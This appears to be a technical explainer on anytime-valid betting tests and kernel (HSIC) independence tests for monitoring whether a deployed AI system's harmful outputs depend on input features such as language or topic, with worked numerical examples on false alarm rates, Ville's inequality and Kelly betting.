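# Anytime-valid betting tests for monitoring deployed AI systems: detecting dependence between inputs and harmful outputs

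## What is monitored, and why repeated looks at the data mislead

Anytime-valid betting tests are statistical tests for data that keep arriving. The person running the test can check the result as often as they like and stop whenever they like, and the probability of a false alarm stays below a limit they chose at the start. They are called betting tests because they measure evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against the hypothesis being tested. Sequential statistics, the study of tests on accumulating data, goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Betting tests that can detect almost any form of dependence between two quantities were developed in the 2020s.

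Anytime-valid betting tests can be used to monitor AI systems after release. A chatbot that is safe on average can still be unsafe for people who speak a particular language or ask about a particular topic. The operator therefore wants to find out quickly from the logs whether harmful outputs are associated with particular kinds of input.

### The log and what to take from it

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the log of a deployed language model as a sequence of completed interactions. Each interaction consists of a prompt with its context, the model's response, and any subsequent feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. Xie proposes computing one score from each interaction, so that statistical tools can be applied to a sequence of scores instead of text.

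A test for dependence uses two values from each interaction, an input X and a harm score Y. The sequence of these pairs is called the stream. X can be a category, such as the request's language, its topic, or the user's group. It can also be an embedding of the prompt, which is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Y can be a yes/no label or a number for how harmful the output is, and it can come from a human reviewer or a classifier.

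*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed data of this kind, using 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a language model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. How often a conversation was rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three counts depended heavily on its topic. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development.

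Those figures depend on the accuracy of the ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If a human rates a conversation mild and the model rates it moderate, the two ratings count as agreeing, but the conversation is still counted as a moderate-or-severe case. A test for dependence detects dependence between X and the score, whether or not the score measures harm accurately.

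An effect of topic is visible in 1.5 million conversations without a subtle test, but it is harder to detect early on, when there are few harmful outputs. In an invented running example, let X = 1 for requests in a minority language, which make up 10% of traffic, and X = 0 for all others. Let Y = 1 for a harmful output. The harm rate is 2% in the minority language and 0.1% elsewhere, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. The table shows the average results for 10,000 requests, alongside those expected if the overall rate were the same but language made no difference.

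| Requests | Number | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs if language made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9 |
| All others | 9,000 | 9 | 26.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29 | 29 |

An operator who tracks only the bottom row sees 29 harmful outputs in either case.

### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to refute. Here it is that X and Y are independent, meaning that the distribution of the harm score is the same whatever the input. The alternative hypothesis is that they are dependent. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) states the null hypothesis for a stream of pairs as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y), so the joint distribution is the product of the two separate ones. In the running example, if X and Y were independent, 0.1 × 0.29% = 0.029% of all requests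 would be in the minority language and produce a harmful output. The true figure is 0.2%, about seven times as high.

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the operator decided beforehand to test once, after 1,000 requests. The log then holds 100 requests in the minority language and three harmful outputs, two of them in response to minority-language requests. Under independence, each harmful output has roughly a one-in-ten chance of coming from a minority-language request, so the p-value is the probability that at least two of the three do, which is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. An operator who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 5% will reject it here.

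Two errors are possible. A false alarm is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and its probability is the false alarm rate, also called the level of the test and written α (alpha). A missed detection is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when dependence exists, and it increases with more data. For example, if the harm rate in the minority language is 2%, the chance that 100 requests in that language produce no harmful output is 0.98^100, or 13%. In such a log, the minority language looks at least as safe as the rest, so even a perfect test could not detect the excess harm.

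The usual tests also assume that the pairs are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) or at least exchangeable. Pairs are i.i.d. if each comes from the same unchanging distribution and none affects any other. This independence is between interactions, and X and Y may still be dependent within each one. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the pairs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Conversations that an auditor picks at random, without replacement, from a closed archive are exchangeable but not independent, since each pick changes what is left. Many tests of independence get their p-value by shuffling the Y values among the X values and counting how often the association in a shuffled log is as strong as in the real one. As Podkopaev and colleagues point out, that p-value is valid only if the pairs are exchangeable.

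### The arithmetic of peeking

The 5% in the example applies to a single look, at a sample size the operator chose in advance. A test with this guarantee is called a fixed-sample or batch test. Peeking means running a batch test repeatedly and raising the alarm the first time the p-value drops below α.

An operator who tests once a day for two weeks, using only that day's requests each time, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm even if language and harm are unrelated. Each test has a 0.95 probability of raising no alarm, so the probability that all fourteen raise none is 0.95^14 = 0.49. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a software library that estimates the performance of AI systems, gives the general formula for t separate batches as 1 − (1 − α)^t, where α is each test's probability of a false alarm. With weekly tests for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm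 is 93%.

Most operators test all the data collected so far, so successive tests overlap. On day fourteen, thirteen fourteenths of the data were already in the day-thirteen test, and the two test statistics have a correlation of about 0.96. If the test raised no alarm yesterday, it will probably raise none today. For a normally distributed test statistic, fourteen equally spaced looks at accumulating data give a false alarm probability of a little over 20%. This is lower than the 51% for independent daily tests, but about four times the intended 5%.

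Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which respondents choose between two profiles at random, so no attribute has any effect. They tested one attribute at the 5% level after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, for a total of 241 looks. The test raised at least one false alarm in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. If the looks had been independent, a false alarm would have been practically certain. In a longer simulation, with 1,479 looks over up to 100 million respondents, the rate passed 90%. The false alarm rate of an anytime-valid test on the same data stayed below 5% throughout.

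The chance of at least one false alarm grows slowly, but it approaches 100% if monitoring never ends. Suppose the operator looks only after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 requests, and so on, with a hundred times as much data each time. At each new look, 99% of the data are new, so the earlier results hardly matter and the operator faces an almost independent 5% chance of a false alarm. Endless monitoring brings endlessly many of these chances, and extra looks in between can only add to the total. The sample has to grow many times over to bring each new chance, which is why the simulated rate needed such enormous samples to climb from 35% to 90%.

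Ramdas and Wang (2024) state the problem formally in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. For each sample size n fixed in advance, a valid p-value satisfies P(p_n ≤ α) ≤ α under the null hypothesis. But an operator who keeps checking the p-value stops at a random time τ, the first n at which p_n ≤ α. For typical tests, this procedure eventually rejects a true null with probability 1, even though the p-value at each fixed n is valid. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) credits the observation to Anscombe in 1954, and the finding that error keeps growing with repeated tests to Armitage and colleagues in 1969.

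This mistake persists because dashboards make it easy to check results repeatedly. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows an example from a commercial platform for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The two versions were identical, but the curve on the display still rose above the 95% significance line for a while. The paper also reports a simulation of a precaution that many users take, accepting a significant result only once a sample-size calculator, given the effect seen so far, shows that the sample is large enough. By 10,000 observations, the false alarm rate was still more than twice its nominal level. The precaution amounts to testing at a different fixed threshold, so repeated looks still inflate the false alarm rate.

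A sounder repair is to divide the 5% among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider a scheme that gives the i-th look a share of 6/(π²i²), so that the shares of infinitely many looks add up to one. This controls false alarms, but by the fourteenth look the p-value has to fall below 0.00016. The scheme makes no allowance for the fact that most of the data at each look are old, and in their simulations it gave consistently looser bounds than a method based on betting. It also restricts the operator to looking at the scheduled times.

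### Why the operator looks anyway

If an operator picks a sample size and waits to reach it before testing, harmful outputs accumulate in the meantime. In the running example, 1,000 requests in the minority language produce twenty harmful outputs, but would produce one if that language had the same harm rate as the others. An operator who runs a single test after 100,000 requests of all kinds therefore lets through about 190 harmful outputs that a system equally safe in both groups would not have produced. Lindon of Netflix similarly writes in *ERCIM News* in 2026 that the longer a degraded software release stays live, the more harm its users suffer. Companies therefore try a release on a small random group of devices and watch the measurements in real time, increasingly including scores that a language model assigns to AI-generated outputs.

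The right sample size also depends on the gap between the two rates, which the operator does not know before testing. By standard formulas, detecting 2% against 0.1% with 80% power takes a few thousand requests, while detecting 0.2% against 0.1% takes more than 100,000. An operator who plans for a small gap will spend weeks longer than necessary if the gap is large, and one who plans for a large gap will probably miss a small one. If a batch test then ends with a p-value of 0.06, the operator cannot validly collect more data and try again. Ramdas and Wang add that a ban on peeking is unenforceable, since the data alone do not show how often someone looked at them, and they would rather build tests that allow for peeking.

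Such a test must be anytime-valid, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the test ever rejects it, at any look, is at most α, however long monitoring lasts. A test can achieve this without wastefully dividing the 5% among the looks by using a wealth process that cannot be expected to grow under the null hypothesis.

A harder problem is that the operator rarely knows what form the dependence takes. A table of four counts can summarize two languages and a yes/no label, but not an embedding with a thousand coordinates, where harmful outputs may be concentrated in a region nobody thought to define. Simple measures can miss dependence even when the input is a single number. For example, if very short and very long prompts are safe but medium-length ones are not, the correlation between length and harm can be zero. Kernel methods, which compare interactions by their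 similarity, can find such patterns, but their batch versions, like any other batch test, are not valid if the operator peeks at the results.

A test's assumptions may also fail as the system and its users change. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider the i.i.d. assumption reasonable for the data developers use to evaluate a model, but less realistic after deployment, where distributions tend to drift slowly. Xie finds even the weaker assumption of exchangeability hard to justify for language models in use: people adapt their prompts to earlier answers, the documents a system retrieves change, tool results enter the conversation, and the operator updates the model. In feedback that Claude.ai users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues saw the share of conversations with moderate or severe ratings rise, but could not say whether the models, the users or the mix of people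 giving feedback had changed. Such drift in the inputs, the harm scores or the relation between them can cause a test to detect dependence when there is none. Some betting tests tolerate more drift than batch tests do.

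## How a betting score limits false alarms over every look

A betting test treats each record in the log as one round of a game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at odds that are fair or worse if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the gambler may get lucky but cannot expect to gain, so large wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis.

### The wealth process

Podkopaev and colleagues write the gambler's wealth after round t as

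K_t = K_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t f_t), with K_0 = 1.

Here f_t is the payoff, the net gain per unit staked, and λ_t is the betting fraction, the share of current wealth that the gambler stakes, between 0 and 1. The payoff is never below −1, so the gambler can lose the stake but cannot go into debt. If the null hypothesis is true, the mean payoff given all earlier records is zero or less.

In the running example, suppose the operator knows that 10% of requests are in the minority language, and the gambler bets only on the language of harmful outputs. Under independence, the next harmful output has a 10% chance of coming from a minority-language request, so the fair odds are 9 to 1. For a harmful output, the payoff is 9 if the request was in the minority language and −1 if it was not, so its mean under independence is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The payoff for a harmless output is always 0. A gambler who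 always stakes half their wealth multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss.

After 1,000 requests, the log held three harmful outputs, two of them in the minority language. The gambler's wealth is then 5.5 × 5.5 × 0.5 = 15. At α = 5%, a betting test raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20, so it does not reject yet, although the batch test rejected on the same data with a p-value of 0.028. The betting test requires stronger evidence here because it allows repeated looks at the data. If the next harmful output is also in the minority language, wealth rises to 83 and the alarm goes off. Kernel betting tests can be run without knowing the 10% share, because they build their payoffs by exchanging the Y values of two records.

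### Bets come before outcomes

The gambler must fix both the payoff rule and the betting fraction before seeing the record they apply to. Suppose the gambler instead looks at the language of each request first, and bets half their money only when it is the minority language. In 10,000 requests with no dependence, about three of the 29 harmful outputs are in that language. The gambler wins all three bets and ends with 5.5³ ≈ 166, even though the null hypothesis is true.

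Few operators would cheat so openly, but some make the same mistake by accident. One might tune the betting fraction on the whole log and replay the log from the beginning, so that each record has influenced the bet placed on it. Another might start the count at the record where a run of harmful outputs begins. Ramdas and Wang note that no method based purely on the data works if someone has removed unfavourable records from the start.

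Under this rule, a bet may still depend on all earlier records. An operator who notices on Monday that harmful outputs cluster in one topic can design a bet on that topic and use it from Tuesday, carrying over the wealth earned so far.

A p-value resembles a bet chosen in hindsight. Before seeing the data, an operator could buy a ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if the p-value is at most 5%, and nothing otherwise. This is a fair bet, equivalent to the ordinary 5% test. If the p-value turns out to be 0.028, the ticket still pays 20. The operator can't claim a return of 1/0.028, or about 36, because, as Shafer (2019) points out in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, only someone who already knew the result could have picked the ticket that paid that much.

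Valid conversions of p-values into betting scores give smaller numbers. Shafer's formula, 1/√p − 1, has a mean of 1 if the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as is typical when the null hypothesis is true. It converts a p-value of 0.028 into a score of 5.0. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, finds that formula unnatural and proposes the negative natural logarithm of p, which also has a mean of 1 and gives 3.6. He objects more generally that infinitely many betting scores are possible, so researchers have to justify their choice by the goals of the study.

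### Why wealth rarely reaches 20

The gambler's wealth K_(t−1) and betting fraction λ_t are already known when round t begins, so under the null hypothesis the expected wealth after the round is K_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × mean payoff). If the mean payoff is zero, this equals K_(t−1), and the wealth process is a martingale, meaning its expected next value, given the past, is its current value. If the mean payoff may also be negative, the process is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative, and a test supermartingale is a supermartingale with the same two properties.

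Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for any test supermartingale

P(K_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

At α = 5%, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At α = 1%, the threshold is 100.

In the proof that de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026) give in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, the gambler stops betting once wealth reaches 1/α. Let T be the first round in which this happens. Stopping at T is a legitimate strategy because the decision uses only past records, so the expected wealth after any number of rounds N is at most 1. The gambler holds at least 1/α in logs where T ≤ N and at least 0 in all others, so the expected wealth is also at least (1/α) × P(T ≤ N). Therefore P(T ≤ N) is at most α. Because this holds for every N, the bound covers monitoring that never ends.

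The bound covers every moment, so it does not depend on the number of looks. An operator who checks only on Fridays may even reject the null hypothesis because wealth passed 20 on a Tuesday and then fell back. Ramdas and Wang also state a version of the inequality for a test in progress. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that wealth will ever reach 20 from now on is at most its current value divided by 20. At a wealth of 10, the probability of a later false alarm could therefore be as high as one half.

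A single bet gives an e-value, which is any nonnegative quantity with an expectation of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a sequence whose value is an e-value whenever the operator stops, provided the decision to stop uses only what is known by then. The operator can stop when wealth first exceeds 20 or after the third complaint, but cannot use the rule "stop at the highest wealth of the year", because nobody can identify the peak until the year is over.

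Test supermartingales are only one kind of e-process, and the difference matters when the null hypothesis allows many distributions. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) describes a gambler who plays a separate game against each distribution and reports only the smallest wealth. For the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, no supermartingale can grow if the gambler uses every detail of the data. Statisticians therefore either report the smallest wealth across games or show the gambler less detail.

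The true false alarm rate is usually below α, and de la Peña and colleagues account exactly for the difference. The starting wealth of 1 equals 1/α times the false alarm probability, plus three nonnegative terms: the average amount by which wealth overshoots the threshold, the average loss from unfavourable bets, and the average wealth left in logs with no alarm. They tested a fair coin against one that lands heads 90% of the time, over at most 50 tosses. A threshold of 20, which corresponds to an α of 5%, gave false alarms in 3.5% of cases, and overshoot accounted for nearly all of the difference.

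With a score built to detect a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the false alarm rate over at most 150 tosses was 2.95%. The rate was below 5% mainly because logs that raised no alarm still held wealth at the end. An operator who commits to stopping at 150 tosses can lower the threshold to about 13.2, which raises the power from 64% to 71%. If monitoring continues past toss 150, the lower threshold's false alarm rate rises above 5%.

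### Testing a harm rate of 1% against 3%

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a system's overall harm rate is 1%, as it was before release, or has risen to 3%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the rate is 3%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. Each harmful output multiplies this ratio by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each harmless one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

The likelihood ratio is also a wealth process in which the gambler stakes 2/99 of current wealth, about 2%, on the next output being harmful, at odds of 99 to 1. If the harm rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1, so the test also works for the null hypothesis that the harm rate is at most 1%. The table shows the wealth after 1,000 outputs.

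| Harmful outputs among 1,000 | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 25 | 1,900 |
| 30 | 520,000 |

The alarm goes off if five of the first 100 outputs are harmful, or 21 of the first 1,000. A system with a 1% harm rate typically produces about ten harmful outputs in 1,000, which leaves the gambler with almost nothing. The average wealth is still exactly 1, because the gambler's wealth is enormous in the few logs with unusually many harmful outputs.

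Wealth can cross 20 only when a harmful output triples it, so it is between 20 and 60 when the alarm sounds. By de la Peña and colleagues' reasoning, the false alarm rate over endless monitoring is therefore between 1/60 (1.7%) and 1/20 (5%).

The operator has to choose the 3% in advance. If the operator instead puts the observed harm rate into the formula after 1,000 outputs, the ratio is never below 1, because the observed rate fits the data at least as well as 1% does. Under the null hypothesis, the ratio then averages about 40.

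The final wealth does not depend on why the log ends where it does. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads, the last five of them in a row. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. A gambler who bet on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time would have a wealth of 1.5⁷ × 0.5 = 8.5 under either plan. An auditor can therefore calculate the gambler's wealth from a complete log without knowing how its owner decided when to stop recording.

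### How much to stake

Any betting fraction keeps the false alarm rate below α, but a poor one can make the test useless. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of a gambler betting at even odds on a coin that wins with probability 3/5. The null hypothesis of a fair coin is false, so the gambler's wealth should grow. The table shows what happens in a typical run of 600 wins and 400 losses.

| Fraction staked | Average multiplier per round | Average log growth per round | Wealth after 1,000 rounds |
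|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.02 | 0.0150 | 3.4 million |
| 1/5 | 1.04 | 0.0201 | 560 million |
| 2/5 | 1.08 | −0.0024 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.20 | minus infinity | 0 |

The average multiplier is highest for a gambler who stakes everything, but that gambler is ruined at the first loss. At 2/5, wealth also shrinks towards zero in the long run, because a win multiplies it by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6, and 1.4⁶⁰⁰ × 0.6⁴⁰⁰ is less than 1. Wealth is a product of multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Over many rounds, the logarithm of wealth grows at about the average log growth per round, which for this coin is

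0.6 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.4 × ln(1 − λ).

Expected log growth is largest where 0.6/(1 + λ) = 0.4/(1 − λ), which gives λ = 1/5. John Kelly proposed maximising expected log growth in 1956. At least for monitoring, this rule has the justification Greenland demands, because an operator wants to detect harm early, and for low false alarm rates the fastest-growing wealth reaches the threshold soonest on average.

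In the test of 1% against 3%, the stake of 2/99 is the Kelly fraction for a gambler who believes the harm rate is 3%. If the gambler is right, log wealth grows by an average of 0.0132 per output. It has to reach a value between ln 20 and ln 60, which takes about 230 to 310 outputs on average.

Overbetting is more dangerous than underbetting. For the 3/5 coin, half of Kelly's fraction still gives three quarters of the best growth, and Ramdas and colleagues mention that some investors bet this half when they are unsure of their beliefs. They also warn against "betting the farm", or staking everything, which can happen by accident. Suppose the gambler uses the harm rate so far as the estimate for the next output. If the first 50 outputs are harmless, the estimate is 0%, and the gambler in effect stakes everything on the next output being harmless. The first harmful output then reduces wealth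 to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Smoothing the estimate so that it never reaches 0% or 100% prevents this. Betting tests for dependence similarly learn the fraction from past payoffs, for instance with the online Newton step, and cap it.

### Hedging by averaging

A gambler who does not know the right alternative can also split the starting wealth among several strategies. The total wealth is then the average of the strategies' wealths, and an average of e-values is also an e-value. If E₁ and E₂ each have an expectation of at most 1, so does (E₁ + E₂)/2, even if both come from the same data.

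Suppose the gambler splits the starting money evenly between a bet on a harm rate of 2% and a bet on 3%. After 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, the 2% bet alone would have turned 1 into 50, and the 3% bet alone would have turned it into 7. The split gives the average, about 29, which is enough for an alarm. An even split always leaves the gambler with at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced. The gambler must choose the weights before seeing the data, because picking the better bet afterwards is another bet in hindsight.

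Koobs and Koning (2026) note in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that the product of independent e-values is an e-value, while a weighted average of e-values is an e-value under any dependence. Dependence can make a product fail. For example, a ticket that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability has an expectation of 1, but multiplying its payoff by itself gives 4 or 0, with an expectation of 2. Successive bets on a log can be multiplied even if they depend on each other, because each has an expectation of at most 1 given everything before it.

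### From Ville to Shafer

Ville used betting strategies to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to test scientific hypotheses. Wald's sequential test compares the likelihood ratio with two thresholds, one for rejecting the null hypothesis and one for accepting it. Ramdas and Wang simulated Wald's test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at most 5%. The best test that fixes the number of tosses in advance needs 280. Wald's test needed about 138 on average when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased.

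In the 1960s, Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins dropped the acceptance threshold from Wald's test. Their "tests of power one" continue until they reject, and they eventually reject with probability 1 if the alternative is true. Monitoring resembles these tests more than Wald's, since an operator has no reason to stop watching a system that looks safe. Monitoring therefore does not get the reduction in sample size that Wald's test provides when the null hypothesis is true.

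Glenn Shafer argued in a 2019 preprint, published as a discussion paper in 2021, that scientists should report the results of bets instead of p-values. Several groups were working on similar ideas under different names, and according to Ramdas and Wang, five researchers agreed on the term "e-value" in 2020. By then, statisticians had extended the method far beyond likelihood ratios. Tests for dependence rely on this extension because inputs and harm scores can be independent whatever their distributions, and there may be no likelihoods to compare.

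### What a 5% limit leaves open

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee quick detection. If the true harm rate is 1.5%, the null hypothesis of 1% is false, but a gambler who bets on 3% still loses money because that bet breaks even at a rate of about 1.8%. Low wealth is therefore not evidence that the system is safe. A gambler who hedges between 2% and 3% would detect a rate of 1.5% after roughly 10,000 outputs.

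Detection is also slow if the harm begins late. Suppose a system produces ten harmful outputs in its first 1,000, leaving a wealth of 0.0001, and its harm rate then jumps to 3%. Wealth must then grow 200,000-fold to reach 20, which takes over 900 more outputs on average, about four times as many as if the harm rate had been 3% from the start. Change-detection methods avoid this delay by restarting the wealth, but they offer a different guarantee.

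Greenland's other objection to Shafer is that the assumptions in real studies are uncertain. For example, suppose a classifier catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A system with a true harm rate of 1% then has a flagged rate of about 2%, and the gambler who bets on 3% slowly makes money. The test correctly rejects a flagged rate of 1%, but the system has not become more harmful.

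The probability that an alarm is false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 systems, of which one has a harm rate of 3% and the others 1%. If monitoring never stops, between 17 and 50 of the 999 sound systems should eventually raise an alarm, so almost all alarms are false even though each test stays within its 5% limit. That limit applies to each wealth process separately, and an operator who wants it to cover all the monitors together has to divide α among them.

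## Kernel measures of dependence and the fixed-sample test

In the running example, the gambler could bet on the minority language because the operator had already singled it out. Kernel methods don't need a group chosen in advance, because they compare records two at a time. If X and Y are dependent, records with similar inputs tend to have harm scores that are more alike than chance would make them. Statisticians first used this idea in batch tests, and the betting test for dependence reuses the same quantities.

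### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives any two inputs a similarity score. A second kernel, l(y, y′), does the same for harm scores. The simplest kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, which suits categories such as languages. For embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/γ²), where d is the distance between embeddings and γ, the bandwidth, sets how close they must be to count as similar. Identical prompts score 1, prompts γ apart score 0.37, and prompts 2γ apart score 0.02.

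A similarity score is a kernel only if each value can be turned into a list of numbers, its features, so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the score. For the equal-or-not kernel on language, the list is (1, 0) for the minority language and (0, 1) for all others. The Gaussian kernel's lists are infinitely long, but nobody has to write them down because the calculations use only the scores.

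The mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature list, so it summarizes the whole distribution, unlike the embedding of a single prompt. In the running example, the mean embedding of X is (0.1, 0.9), the shares of the two language groups. For pairs, multiplying every feature of X by every feature of Y gives a table for each record, and the mean embedding is the average of these tables over all records. With equal-or-not kernels, the average table contains the joint probabilities, such as 0.002 for a harmful output in the minority language.

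If X and Y are independent, the average table equals the table of products of the two mean embeddings. The difference between these tables is the cross-covariance operator. When the feature lists are finite, this operator is the covariance matrix between the features of X and Y, as *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) points out.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures the size of this difference:

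HSIC(X, Y) = ‖μ_XY − μ_X ⊗ μ_Y‖².

Here μ_XY is the mean embedding of the pairs, μ_X and μ_Y are the mean embeddings of X and Y separately, and ⊗ stands for the table of all products. For finite feature lists, the squared norm ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries, of which the running example has four.

| Type of record | Actual probability | Probability under independence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
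| Minority language, harmful | 0.00200 | 0.00029 | +0.00171 |
| Minority language, harmless | 0.09800 | 0.09971 | −0.00171 |
| Other language, harmful | 0.00090 | 0.00261 | −0.00171 |
| Other language, harmless | 0.89910 | 0.89739 | +0.00171 |

The four differences all have size 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.00171, which is the covariance of X and Y. HSIC is therefore 4 × 0.00171², or about 0.0000117. *USP* (Berrett and Samworth, 2021) tests whether two categorical variables are independent using the same sum of squared differences, which it defines without kernels.

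HSIC is tiny here mainly because harmful outputs are rare. Even if every harmful output were in the minority language and the overall harm rate stayed at 0.29%, HSIC would be only 0.000027, so its size is a poor guide to how serious a disparity is.

### When zero means independence

HSIC is zero whenever X and Y are independent, but the converse depends on the kernels. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same mean embedding. Gretton (2015) proved in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that, for a broad class of kernels, the converse holds if the kernels for X and Y are both characteristic. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at any bandwidth, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes. The equal-or-not kernel on a finite set of categories is also characteristic, because its mean embedding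 lists the probability of every category.

The linear kernel, which multiplies two numbers, is not characteristic. Its only feature is the number itself, so the mean embedding is the mean, and HSIC with two linear kernels is the squared covariance. Linear-kernel HSIC therefore misses the earlier pattern in which only medium-length prompts lead to harmful outputs. If short, medium and long prompts (coded as 1, 2 and 3) are equally common and 3% of outputs for medium prompts are harmful, HSIC is zero with linear kernels and 0.00013 with equal-or-not kernels.

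HSIC can miss dependence if only one of the two kernels is characteristic. In Gretton's counterexample, points are spread evenly around a circle, with a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one. At each horizontal position, the point is equally likely to be above or below the centre, so the average height is always zero and HSIC is zero too, even though the coordinates are dependent. A linear kernel on a graded harm score could likewise miss a topic whose scores split between the extremes, if other topics have the same average. For a yes/no label, a linear kernel is enough because the mean determines the whole distribution.

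With three or more variables, such as language, topic and harm, the kernels must meet a stricter condition. *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017) shows that using a characteristic kernel on each variable may miss some departures from joint independence.

### Estimating HSIC from a log

HSIC can also be written using only similarity scores. For two independent records, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), centring the score k(X, X′) means subtracting each input's average similarity to a random input and adding the average similarity of two random inputs. The harm scores are centred in the same way. HSIC is the expected product of the two centred scores (*Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data*, 2026). In the running example, the centred input score is 1.62 for two minority-language requests, 0.02 for two other requests and −0.18 for a mixed pair.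 A match between two rare values therefore counts much more than a match between two common ones.

To estimate HSIC from t records, let K be the t × t table of similarity scores between inputs and L the corresponding table for harm scores. Podkopaev and colleagues use the estimator

tr(KHLH) / t²,

where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/t, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying by H does the centring. The formula amounts to centring both tables, multiplying them entry by entry, and averaging the t² products.

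In the running example's log of 1,000 requests, two of the three harmful outputs were in the minority language. The observed covariance is 0.002 − 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0017, so the estimate is 4 × 0.0017² = 0.0000116, close to the true value. The estimate is never negative and is usually above zero even when X and Y are independent, so the operator needs to know how large it can get by chance. This depends on the distributions of X and Y, which are unknown.

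### The permutation test

A permutation test answers this by shuffling the log:

1. Compute the HSIC estimate T for the real log.
2. Leave the X values in place, put the Y values in a random order, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle M times, for example 1,000 times.
4. Count the shuffled logs with an estimate of at least T, add 1, and divide by M + 1. This is the p-value. Reject independence if it is at most α.

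In the 1,000-request log, each shuffle assigns the three harmful labels to random requests. The estimate reaches the value from the unshuffled log only if at least two of those labels go to minority-language requests, which happens in 2.8% of shuffles. The p-value is therefore about 0.03, which agrees with the direct calculation. When X is an embedding, that direct calculation isn't available, but the four steps are the same.

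Adding 1 counts the real log as one of the M + 1 orderings. If X and Y are independent and the records are exchangeable, the real ordering is no more likely than any shuffled one to give an unusually large estimate, so the probability that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that this limit holds for any number of records and permutations. It also proves that if the kernel is universal, a property closely related to being characteristic, the test's power approaches 100% as the log grows.

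Exchangeability matters because a shuffle may pair Monday's request with Friday's harm score. The shuffled log is a fair comparison only if it was as likely to occur as the real one. This condition can fail when traffic and harm rates change during the week.

For categorical data, the standard alternative is Pearson's chi-squared test, which needs no shuffling. It divides each squared difference between observed and expected counts by the expected count, then compares the total with a standard distribution. That comparison is unreliable when expected counts are small. The 1,000-request log has an expected count of 0.3 for harmful outputs in the minority language, and Pearson's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 instead of 0.028. Berrett and Samworth construct two-by-two tables in which the test at the 1% level has a false alarm rate of up to about 10%, however large the sample.

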